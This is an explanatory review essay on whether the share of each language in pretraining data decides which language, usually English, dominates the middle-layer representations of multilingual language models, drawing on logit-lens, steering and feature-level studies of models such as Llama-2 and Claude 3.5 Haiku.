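# Does training data decide which language anchors a language model's middle layers?

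## What it means for a language to anchor a model's middle layers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time, and most current models can do so in many languages. Text passes through a stack of layers in the network, and researchers often find something close to English words in the middle layers, even when neither the prompt nor the answer contains any English. The best-known example comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), who asked Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer produced the correct character, 花, but several earlier layers favoured "flower". Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar English default in the middle layers of three newer models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

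English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, so the simplest explanation is that middle layers lean towards whichever language supplied most of the text. Testing this requires an exact definition of "close to English words", because a middle layer contains only numbers.

### From text to numbers and back

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

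The model then swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers whose length depends on the model (4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2, 8,192 in the largest). Each layer updates these vectors by adding something to them. At any one position, a layer computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \Delta,$$

where the layer works out the addition $\Delta$ from the old vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. The smallest Llama-2 has 32 layers and the largest 80, so a single token leaves behind a trail of 32 to 80 hidden states, all of the same length.

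To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix *U*, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit. Each logit is a dot product: multiply the hidden state and the token's row entry by entry, then add up the results. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

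$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad z = Uh.$$

Training scores only this final distribution, so nothing requires the hidden states in the middle layers to resemble a word in any language.

### The logit lens

Since hidden states keep the same length throughout, one can take a state from any layer and treat it as if it were the last. This is the logit lens:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Uh), \qquad h \text{ from any layer.}$$

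The state first goes through the same rescaling step that precedes the unembedding at the top of the model. The method needs no extra training. It probably works as well as it does because each layer adds to the state instead of rebuilding it, so a direction that has a meaning at the top often has a similar one in lower layers.

A hypothetical model with two numbers per hidden state is enough to show what the lens picks up. The first number represents the concept "flower", and the second represents language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. The unembedding has three rows: (3, +1) for "flower", (2, −1) for 花, and (0, 0) for an unrelated word. When the model is translating into Chinese, its hidden state is (1, 0) in the middle layers and (1, −1.5) near the top.

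| Hidden state | "flower" | 花 | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, (1, 0) | logit 3, probability 0.71 | logit 2, probability 0.26 | logit 0, probability 0.04 |
| Later layer, (1, −1.5) | logit 1.5, probability 0.12 | logit 3.5, probability 0.86 | logit 0, probability 0.03 |

(The rows do not sum exactly to one because of rounding.)

The middle state has a language coordinate of zero, so it is not specifically English. The lens still gives "flower" because the row for "flower" extends further along the concept axis than the row for 花 does. Later layers then push the language coordinate down, and once it falls below −0.5, the lens gives 花 instead. Wendler and colleagues described Llama-2 in a similar way, with English tokens having the stronger concept component. They attributed this to the model's overwhelming exposure to English in training, but that explanation needs testing.

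One could add a third coordinate on which all three rows are zero. The state's value on that coordinate would not affect the logits, though later layers could still use it. Wendler and colleagues found that much of a middle-layer state in Llama-2 points in directions roughly like this, nearly at right angles to the token rows. So the lens shows only the part of the state that relates to words, which is fairly small in the middle layers.

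The lens also gives only tokens, and a token doesn't always identify a language. For example, "an" is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts with one obvious answer and comparing the probability of that answer in each language. For Chinese, their cleanest case, they kept only words that were a single token in both Chinese and English. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, extended the comparison to longer words by feeding in the correct tokens one at a time and multiplying their probabilities at a given layer. For ordinary text with no set answer, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used a large web corpus to estimate how strongly each token indicates each language, then weighted those estimates by the lens probabilities.

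Any such procedure is a probe, and the language it assigns to a middle-layer state is the latent language. Nobody observes a latent language directly. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, treat it as an estimate. They found that different probes give different estimates, and that the plain logit lens is among those that lean more towards English.

An anchor language has to meet a stricter condition than a latent language. English anchors a model only if middle-layer states from many input languages lie closer to English words than to words of other languages, including the language of the prompt. If Japanese prompts produce states closest to Japanese words and French prompts produce states closest to French words, every prompt has a latent language but the model has no anchor.

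### Three claims that often run together

People who say a model "thinks in English" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

**The model has a shared space.** On this claim, sentences with the same meaning end up close together in the middle layers, whatever their language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises the usual account: early layers map the input language into a common space of concepts, middle layers work there, and late layers map the result into the output language. Wu and colleagues turned the idea into a test. A sentence's hidden state should be more similar to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the same language as the translation:

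$$\mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{sentence}},\, h_{\text{translation}}) > \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{sentence}},\, h_{\text{unrelated}}).$$

On 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, the inequality held on average, most clearly in the middle layers. Similarity alone does not show that the model uses the shared space. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by copying hidden states from one translation prompt into another. They could change either the concept or the language of the output while keeping the other the same. They also averaged the states for one concept across several languages. Llama-2 translated better when they inserted this average, which would be surprising if each language kept its own separate version of the concept.

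These results are consistent with a hidden state being the sum of a concept part and a language part, much like the two coordinates in the flower example. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, wrote the state for "capital of Canada" as an Ottawa part plus an English part, and replaced the English part with a Dutch part when the prompt is Dutch.

Shared middle-layer states still carry information about the input language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, took parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions and computed the average state for each language in a small Llama model. At layer 8 of 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average. This is consistent with the result from Wu and colleagues, because states can cluster by language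 and still line up by meaning across clusters. The test Wu and colleagues used compares a translation with another sentence in the same language, so whatever sets that language apart is present on both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out.

**The shared space lies nearer to one language's words.** This is the anchor claim. For a Chinese prompt in a model with an English anchor, it says that the middle-layer state is closer to the row for the English continuation than to the row for the Chinese one:

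$$\mathrm{sim}(h,\, U_{\text{flower}}) > \mathrm{sim}(h,\, U_{花}).$$

If similarity means the dot product, this is the same as asking which word gets the higher probability under the logit lens. The term comes from Wu and colleagues, who describe the shared space as "anchored" by tokens of the dominant training language.

A shared space can exist without an anchor. If the row for "flower" in the example were (2, +1) instead of (3, +1), the middle state (1, 0) would give "flower" and 花 the same probability, 0.47 each. The two languages would still share the concept, but the middle state would be no closer to one than to the other. Wu and colleagues may have found a real case in BLOOM, a model trained on a fairly even mix of languages. Translations lay close together in its middle layers, but no language clearly dominated there.

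**The model translates into that language and back.** On this view, the model turns a French prompt into English, works out an English answer, and translates it into French in the last layers. Wendler and colleagues instead interpret Llama-2 as working in concepts that are shared across languages but biased towards English. They quote, without endorsing it, a news report that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Schut and colleagues come closer to the translation view. They report that models choose nouns and verbs in a space near English before converting them into the target language, while grammatical words such as the French "du" mostly don't go through this step.

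The top word under the lens cannot settle this disagreement. If the middle state has an explicit English component, say (1, +1.5), "flower" gets a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for the state with no English component. A lens plot would show "flower" in both cases. The averaging experiment doesn't rule out translation either, since states that had already turned into English would presumably average well too. Distinguishing the two views requires evidence about what later layers do with the state.

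We can answer whether training data decides the anchor language without knowing whether anything the model does internally should count as translation.

### Pretraining share and the kinds of model

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A language's pretraining share is the fraction of those tokens that are in that language. A small share can still be a lot of text. Chinese made up only 0.13% of Llama-2's two trillion pretraining tokens, but that was still 2.6 billion tokens.

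Zhong, Liu and colleagues group models by how they were trained on different languages. An English-centric model, such as Llama-2, had mostly English pretraining text. A continued-pretrained model starts as a trained English-centric model, which developers then train further on new text, often in one new language. A balanced model is trained from scratch on comparable amounts of text in two or more languages. The figures below come from their work and from an earlier study of Japanese models, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024).

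| Model | Kind | English | Second language | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English-centric | 89.7% | 0.1% Japanese | 10.2% |
| Swallow | Continued-pretrained, from Llama-2 | 10% of added text | 90% Japanese, of added text | 0% |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | Balanced | 50% | 50% Japanese | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | Balanced | 33.3% | 32.1% French | 34.6% |
| Jais-family 6.7B | Balanced | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | 11.6% |
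| Baichuan2 | Balanced | undisclosed | undisclosed (Chinese) | undisclosed |

The 90% Japanese figure in Swallow's row covers only the 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining, which came on top of Llama-2's two trillion. Over both phases, about 86% of the tokens were English and a little over 4% were Japanese. These shares are rough because Swallow has a larger vocabulary than Llama-2 and so splits text into tokens differently. Swallow's middle layers should look much like Llama-2's if the anchor follows total share, but not if recent text counts for more.

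"Balanced" is also a loose label. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic. Baichuan2's developers have not published the language shares of its training data. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call it balanced, but Wu and colleagues call the same model family Chinese-dominant. Finding English or Chinese in Baichuan2's middle layers is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining share than the same finding in a model whose mix is known.

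## The case that the largest language in the corpus becomes the anchor

Llama-2 is a better starting point than Baichuan2 because Meta published its language shares. Meta's researchers ran a language classifier over the pretraining text, and *MEXA* (2024) reports that 27 languages each made up more than 0.005% of the data. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reproduces the top of the list, with English first, an "unknown" category second at 8.38%, and German third at 0.17%. The unknown category is partly programming code, which also contains many English words. All the identified languages other than English together make up less than 2%. The pretraining data contained more than 500 tokens of English for every token of German, and nearly 700 for every token of Chinese.

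On this view, that imbalance fully explains why English is the anchor. A model's shared space settles near the words it has seen most, and the properties of English itself play no part. If Meta had collected 90% Finnish text, the representations in the middle layers would be closest to Finnish words.

Researchers who hold versions of this view differ on how much the anchor language affects a model's processing. Wendler and colleagues claim only a bias towards English. Schut and colleagues make the stronger claim that current models "make key decisions in a representation space closest to English", whatever the input and output languages.

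### The Llama-2 experiment

The founding evidence comes from Wendler and colleagues, who tested Llama-2 at all three of its sizes: 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They used three kinds of prompt. With Chinese as the output language, they worked as follows:

- **Translation.** The prompt gives four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word with the translation missing.
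- **Repetition.** The prompt gives four Chinese words, each written twice, then a fifth written once.
- **Cloze.** The prompt describes something in Chinese and leaves a blank for its name. A flower, for instance, is often a gift and grows in gardens. Two solved examples come first.

None of these prompts contains English or calls for an English answer, so any English in the middle layers has to come from the model.

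The researchers kept only Chinese words that were a single token in both Chinese and English, which left 139, mostly nouns. They also built lists of 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, dropping any that began with the same token as the English word. For example, they dropped French "photographier" because it shares the token "photo" with "photograph". They then applied the logit lens at each layer, at the last position of each prompt.

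In the largest model, the translation prompts passed through three stages. The table gives the entropy of the lens distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The entropy would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and 1 bit if two tokens each had half the probability.

| Layers of Llama-2-70B | Entropy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
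| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The two smaller models behaved similarly, as did the cloze prompts at every size. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it late and rose steeply over the last five layers.

The results were less uniform when the model only had to repeat a word. English still came first for German, French and Russian words, which is surprising for a task that requires no translation. For Chinese words, Chinese rose together with English, possibly because all the Chinese words were single tokens. Estonian is very scarce in Llama-2's training text. The 7-billion-parameter model went through English when translating into Estonian, but it favoured the Estonian word from the middle layers on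 when copying.

Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, a model from another company. This is good evidence that some models have an English anchor, but much weaker evidence about why. English is the largest language in Llama-2's training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its share from anything special about English itself. The researchers did not vary the training mix, but listed this as future work.

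The result also dates from 2024 and concerns an old family of models. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation test in 2026, with more languages and again no English in the prompts or answers, Llama-2-7B still gave English words a high probability. English was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, which are both more multilingual. The frequency view predicts this order. However, full training mixes weren't available, so the researchers ranked the models by their scores on multilingual questions, which provides only indirect evidence about the effect of English's share of the training data.

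Newer models are also trained heavily on English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix of languages in the training data of widely used open models from text the models generated at random, and found a strong bias towards English.

### From Llama-2 to a general rule

Wu and colleagues generalized the Llama-2 finding from English to whatever language is dominant in a model. They call this the semantic hub hypothesis, after a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain links what we know from sight, sound and language. Under this hypothesis, when a text is not in the model's dominant language, the middle-layer state should be closer to the next word in the dominant language than to the next word in the text's own language, as in the inequality for "flower" and 花. For a Chinese text meaning "This paper is so hard to", an English-dominant model's middle-layer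 state should be closer to "write" than to 写, even though the model will eventually produce 写.

The inequality can hold for ordinary text as well as word puzzles. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the next Chinese token with the first token of its English translation. In early layers, the lens decoded neither token more often than chance. After layer 17, the English token was clearly more probable, and it remained more probable until layer 31.

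A similar effect appears in computer code, which suggests that it isn't limited to human languages. After a comma in a Python list, the next token is usually another item. But in Llama-2's middle layers, the lens favoured "and", which is how an English speaker might continue a list.

Later layers also respond to changes made in English. Wu and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's states while it was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This made the continuation more positive, about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese words did. We would expect equal success from any shared space, with or without an anchor. Schut and colleagues found that vectors computed in English worked better than those computed in the language of the text, which is stronger evidence that English has a special position. But English vectors might just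 be less noisy, because the model was trained on more English.

### How frequency could produce an anchor

Wendler and colleagues don't describe how exposure to English would produce the bias. In one possible mechanism, English tokens get more training, English output vectors therefore become more closely tied to concepts, and the model learns other languages by building on the representations it has already formed for English. The evidence for these three steps is uneven.

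**English tokens get more training.** A model learns through many small corrections, called gradient updates, and training corrects a token's input vector when that token appears in the text. *TIDE* (2026) derives that the most common tokens receive several orders of magnitude more total gradient signal than the rarest. The calculation compares tokens rather than languages, but a language that makes up 0.13% of the corpus will have few common tokens.

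The unembedding works differently, because every row gets a correction at every position. If training uses plain gradient descent, the row for token *i* changes by

$$U_i \leftarrow U_i + \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h,$$

where *h* is the last hidden state, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave the token, *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that token really came next and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small step size. Suppose the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.2. If "flower" comes next, its row moves towards the hidden state by 0.8η times *h*. If another word comes next, it moves away by 0.2η times *h*. These pulls and pushes balance, on average, once the model predicts the token as often as it occurs. So plain gradient descent gives a rare word a low probability overall, but no lower than it should be.

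Most language models use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which divide each correction by a running estimate of the size of recent corrections. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) explains why this puts rare tokens at a disadvantage. The estimate is largest just after a rare token appears, so the optimizer shrinks the upward correction. The estimate then decays during the long gap before the token appears again, so the optimizer shrinks the small downward corrections much less. The words of a small language may therefore be less well trained than their counts suggest, though this result too is about single tokens.

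**English output vectors become more closely tied to concepts.** A 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread provides evidence of this tie. Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its hidden states down into features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable. Most of the features they had grouped as multilingual were active for all three prompts. But the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the others, while the French and Chinese words depended more on extra features specific to their language. This resembles the flower example, where the row for "flower" extended further along the concept axis. The study did not vary the training data, so it doesn't show whether frequency caused the tie.

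It is also not obvious why more training on English should affect the *middle* layers. The update above moves the row for "flower" towards the last hidden state, usually in an English sentence, but not directly towards the middle-layer state in a Chinese sentence.

One possible link is economy. If 90% of the text is English, a middle-layer state that already sits near English words leaves the later layers with little to change nine times out of ten. As a rough illustration, put English words at +1 on a language coordinate and Chinese words at −1, and let *c* be the position of the middle-layer states. If *s* is the English share and the rest is Chinese, the average squared distance the later layers have to cover is

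$$s(1-c)^2 + (1-s)(1+c)^2,$$

which is smallest when *c* = 2*s* − 1. With 90% English, the best position is 0.8, close to English. With equal shares it is 0, and with 10% English it is −0.8, close to Chinese. If the cost were the plain distance instead of its square, the best position would jump from one end to the other as soon as English fell below half. This is only an illustration of how share might matter, since real training does not minimise either quantity directly.

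**Other languages may reuse abstractions the model learned from English.** In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B often use the same internal direction for a grammatical concept across many languages. They suggest that learning one language deeply might produce abstractions that other languages can reuse, whereas a balanced corpus might produce abstractions that stay separate.

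Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues tested a version of this idea in small models in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024). They made a second "language" by giving every English token a duplicate with a different ID, so the two languages had identical grammar and meanings but no tokens in common. They then trained models with 85 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens, split either 50/50 or 90/10 between English and its clone.

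The models aligned the two languages much more closely under the uneven split, as measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | 50/50 split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of matching tokens' vectors | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Similarity of the gradients from matching texts | 0.07 | 0.53 |

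The second row means that, under the uneven split, what the model learned in one language was more likely to help in the other. As a result, after only 120 million tokens of the rarer language, the model predicted it as well as a single-language model would have after about 250 million. Under the even split, training on both languages made the model slightly worse at each.

The alignment effect disappeared when Schäfer and colleagues used English and French. French benefited a little from a 90% English corpus, but the hidden states of translated sentences were no more similar than when the two languages had equal shares, and the benefit shrank with longer training. The researchers suggest that models this small may rely on surface features shared by clones but not by real languages. Larger models might behave differently, but for now the controlled evidence for attachment comes from languages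 that are identical except for their token numbers.

In studies of real languages, attachment looks plausible but messier. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined facts that rarely appeared in the training text. When a model recalled such a fact correctly in a language other than English, its hidden states for the fact were more similar to the English ones than when it failed. This is a correlation, and it may not always involve the largest language. The researchers suspect that Ukrainian benefits more from Russian, which shares its script, than from English.

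English representations also shift when a model learns another language, so English isn't a fixed point to which other languages align. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only and bilingual models that had seen the same amount of English, and found that adding a second language changed where English concepts lay. The difference appeared by the first saved checkpoint and lasted throughout training.

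A model can learn some grammar in smaller languages before it shows much sign of a general way to translate, so the order of learning is not simply English first and the rest later. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50% English and 6.25% each of eight other languages. By 9.5 billion tokens, it scored above 90% on subject-verb agreement in all six European languages tested. It began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations only at around 11 billion. The model could still have linked word meanings in the smaller languages to English, which the study did not test directly. Each smaller language's 6.25% share was also far larger than the share of any language other than English in Llama-2's training data.

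Studying finished models cannot establish how the anchor first forms. *OpenSeal* (2026) followed two 7-billion-parameter models across training checkpoints and found that English dominated around layer 24 on a Chinese cloze task. But these models were undergoing continued pretraining, so the results show that an anchor persisted but don't explain where it came from.

### Four predictions

The frequency view can be right even if the details of this mechanism are wrong. The view depends on whether the anchor changes when the training mix does, and it implies four predictions about that.

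1. **The anchor flips when another language leads the corpus.** In a model trained mostly on Chinese, English prompts should produce middle-layer states closer to Chinese words than to English ones. This is the most direct way to separate being the largest language from being English. An English anchor in a model known to have read mostly Chinese would be a serious problem for the view.

2. **The anchor weakens as the shares even out.** With equal amounts of English and French, neither language should have much of a lead. Any English lead that remained would need another explanation, such as the tokenizer, the probe or something about the English text itself.

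3. **The anchor grows with share.** If models differ only in their language mix, those with more English should show a larger English lead. The view does not say whether this happens gradually or suddenly, as the two versions of the distance calculation show. Comparing commercial models is a poor test, because they also differ in size, tokenizer and much else.

4. **Enough training in a new language moves the anchor.** Llama-2 read about 1.8 trillion English tokens, so on a simple total, another language would need a similar amount to catch up. There is some reason to expect that less would do, since models can forget a language they stop seeing. When Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on one clone for the first half of training and only on the other for the second half, its perplexity on the first clone (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) ended above one billion. A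 model trained on the same amount of the first clone alone scored 25.3.

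## Three rival explanations of the English reading

All four predictions assume that English in the middle layers is a real property of the model, and that English's share of the training text produced it. Researchers have questioned both assumptions. Some think the middle layers work in no particular language and only look English through the lens. Others suspect the vocabulary and the probe account for part of the English reading. English may also have a real influence on the middle layers, but for some reason other than its quantity. All three explanations can be true at once, and none rules out some effect of frequency.

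### A shared space that belongs to no language

Wendler and colleagues came to this view by treating hidden states as points in space instead of reading words off them. Much of a middle-layer state lies in directions that the lens doesn't detect, and they set out to measure how much. The token rows of the largest Llama-2 span all 8,192 dimensions, but half of their total variation lies in the quarter of directions where they vary most. A state therefore has plenty of room for information that barely affects the scores.

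Their measure, token energy, compares the angles between a hidden state and the token rows with the angles between the token rows themselves:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h,\, U_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(U_s,\, U_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

An energy of 100% means a state lies as close to the vocabulary as a randomly chosen token's row does. Energy is a square root, so at 20% the average squared cosine is only 4% of its value for a random token.

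When the 70-billion-parameter model translated into Chinese, energy stayed at about 20% for the first 70 layers, even after English became the leading language at layer 41. Energy rose to about 30% only in layers 71–80, as Chinese replaced English.

Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers into three phases. In the first 40 layers, the model assembles its input, for instance by joining the tokens of a word that the tokenizer split. In the next 30, it holds a concept, along with information about the context and the language of the answer. The last ten layers turn the concept into a word and discard information that doesn't help predict the next token, which is why energy rises.

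The lens can give an English word a probability near 1, even though the state has so little to do with words, because hidden states are long. In this model they have a length of about 90 when they reach the unembedding, while token rows average 1.52. A cosine of 0.1 with one row, an angle of about 84 degrees, therefore gives a logit of nearly 14. If every other token had a logit of zero, that token would get a probability of about 97%.

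In the flower example, if the middle state (1, 0) gains a third coordinate that no token row uses, with a value of 5, only about 4% of the squared length of (1, 0, 5) lies along the concept axis and none lies along the language axis. The new state's token energy is about 21%, close to Llama-2's. This calculation excludes the unrelated word, because a row of zeros has no angle. If we ignore the rescaling step, the extra coordinate changes none of the logits, so the lens still gives "flower" a probability of 0.71, although the state contains nothing specific to English.

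Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 works in "concepts that are biased toward English". They call English a pivot only in this semantic sense. On their account, frequency still matters, but it has to explain why English rows lie closer to the concepts.

Low energy is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. Even at the last layer, where the model predicts a Chinese word, the energy is only about 30%. So an energy of 20% doesn't by itself rule out that a middle-layer state contains an English word along with much other information.

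Experiments that change a model's features are more informative. In the Transformer Circuits Thread study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, 20 of the 27 multilingual features were active for all three versions of the "small" prompt. Anthropic's researchers also replaced parts of the computation one at a time:

- They suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym", which they had taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used.
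- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the early features that detect the language of the prompt. The model gave the same answer in a different language.

The model thus seems to handle the operation, the word and the language separately. The synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' normal strength, but that threshold was similar in all three languages. These swaps don't fully exclude an English intermediate step, though, because features from an English prompt would also work on the French prompt if the model had already turned it into English.

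The researchers also compared whole paragraphs with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, so larger models may share more features across languages.

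English still had a special position. Shared features had a stronger direct link to English words, and the features that detect an English quotation mark worked mainly by suppressing other features that inhibit English. The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation in which English is the default output.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for the same kind of sharing in grammar. They trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

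Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers deleted every feature that at least two languages shared, the average accuracy of the Llama-3 classifiers fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. Changing a single feature while the model was translating could also turn a singular into a plural, or present tense into past.

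The overlap was similar in Llama-3, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya, whose developers set out to cover 23 languages. This is evidence that sharing doesn't depend much on how balanced the training data is across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a shared space even in a small model trained without English.

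But a shared space can still lie closer to one language than another. Brinkmann and colleagues did not measure how close the grammatical features were to English words, and expect concepts in English-heavy models to lean towards how English handles them. They also trained both autoencoders on mostly English text, which might favour features that English uses, although they checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct other languages.

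### English from the vocabulary and the probe

The lens can only score tokens in the model's vocabulary. Suppose that "flower" is one token but its Russian equivalent takes three. Training can then bring the row for "flower" in the unembedding matrix close to the concept. The Russian word has no row of its own, and its first token shares its row with every other Russian word that starts with that token. A state that holds only the concept would probably give "flower" a higher score than the Russian word's first token, even if the model represented the concept equally well in both languages.

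Wendler and colleagues raised this possibility to explain why English had no clear lead when Llama-2 repeated Chinese words. All of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. They suggest that a shortage of whole-word tokens "forces latents through an English-biased semantic space".

Their other results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The same single-token Chinese words still came after English in the translation and cloze tasks, and Estonian led English in the copying task even though only one of its 99 words was a single token.

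The logit lens could introduce English that isn't in the middle-layer state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, points out that the lens assumes the state is already in the format the output layer expects. If the state isn't in that format, the decoded tokens may distort what it contains. The review adds that the lens is correlational, meaning that it shows what someone could recover from a state, which may differ from what the model uses.

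Bayazit and colleagues go further and argue that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim", because probes disagree and nobody can check them against a known answer.

This explanation overlaps with the frequency view. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that two models reverted to English when researchers removed the direction that marked the current language. Steering the models towards English was also much easier than steering them away from it. The proposed reason, still a hypothesis, is that English-heavy training text biases the unembedding. If so, the lens gives an English reading because the output rows favour English, and they favour it because so much of the training text is English.

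### Other reasons for English to pull

Two languages with equal shares of the training text may not influence a model equally. English has a particular role in programming, in translation and on the web, and each of these could give it more influence than its token count would suggest. The English default that Qian and Scherrer found in newer models would need an explanation of this kind if English turned out to make up a modest part of those models' training text.

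**Code.** Most programming languages use English keywords such as "while" and "return", whatever language the programmer speaks. A corpus that lists code as a separate category therefore contains more English than its official share. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found that English words and programming keywords ranked above the expected output in the middle layers, then fell below it in later layers. This shows that English appears when a model works on code, but not that training on code put it there. If code matters only because it contains English words, the frequency view can explain its effect by counting those words as English.

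**Translation data.** If most translated text pairs some language with English, a model can learn French–English and Japanese–English links much more easily than direct French–Japanese ones. It would then connect French and Japanese through English. Körner and colleagues did not deliberately add translations to their nine-language corpus, but some got in by accident. Translations between English and another language were the most common, which they attributed to English's larger share of the corpus. That share may therefore be the underlying cause here too.

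Translations may also matter less than this argument requires. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained models on data with different proportions of translated sentences and found very little effect on how closely languages aligned (*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*). At most, translations made the alignment appear sooner.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that bilingual documents, under 2% of the corpus, were critical for translation but had little effect on other cross-lingual tasks. Neither result settles whether training data decides the anchor language, because two languages can align closely without either being the anchor. The second suggests some caution about translation prompts, because a model may use a hub more when translating than in other tasks.

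*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) attributes English's dominant role to the "abundance, diversity, and quality" of English web text. Only abundance concerns English's share of the training data. Wider coverage of topics and cleaner writing might help a model form concepts that other languages can reuse, even if it trains on no more English than any other language.

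Their experiments give this idea mixed support. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages, and separately on languages written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or both as the main language. Up to a 50% share, English and Russian helped the smaller languages about equally. From 60%, Russian helped slightly more, and using both worked best overall.

If English had a strong inherent advantage, we might expect it to beat Russian at the same share. But Russian is closely related to most of these languages and shares a script with many of them, so English may have some other advantage that makes up for this. Also, the experiment measured how well the models predicted text, which doesn't necessarily show which language is nearest to their middle layers.

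### Where the explanations part

The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation predicts. For the no-language view, "it" means the English reading under the lens, because on that view the shared space does not belong to English.

| Question | Share of the text | No-language space | Vocabulary and probe | Other pull of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the anchor flip when another language leads the corpus? | Yes | The reading may flip, but the shared space remains | Only if the vocabulary also favours that language | Late, or not at all |
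| Does further training in a new language move it? | Yes, with enough text | The output rows may move more than the middle layers | Mainly if the vocabulary or output rows change | More slowly than token counts imply |
| Does it vanish when shares are equal? | Yes | Yes, if the output rows are equally close to the concepts | Not if the vocabulary still favours English | No, English keeps a lead |
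| Does it scale with share? | Yes | Only through the output rows | It follows the supply of whole-word tokens | Yes, but English leads at any given share |
| Does it survive a new tokenizer? | Yes | Depends on the new output rows | No, or it weakens | Yes |
| Does it survive another probe? | Yes | Not if the probe ignores the output rows | No, or it weakens | Yes |

A flip from English to another anchor language counts most against the idea that English has a special pull. It does less to separate the effect of a language's share of the training data from the effect of vocabulary. Developers usually build a tokenizer from text much like the training text, so a Chinese-heavy model is likely to have more Chinese tokens as well. Separating the two effects requires models that use the same tokenizer but are trained on different mixes of languages.

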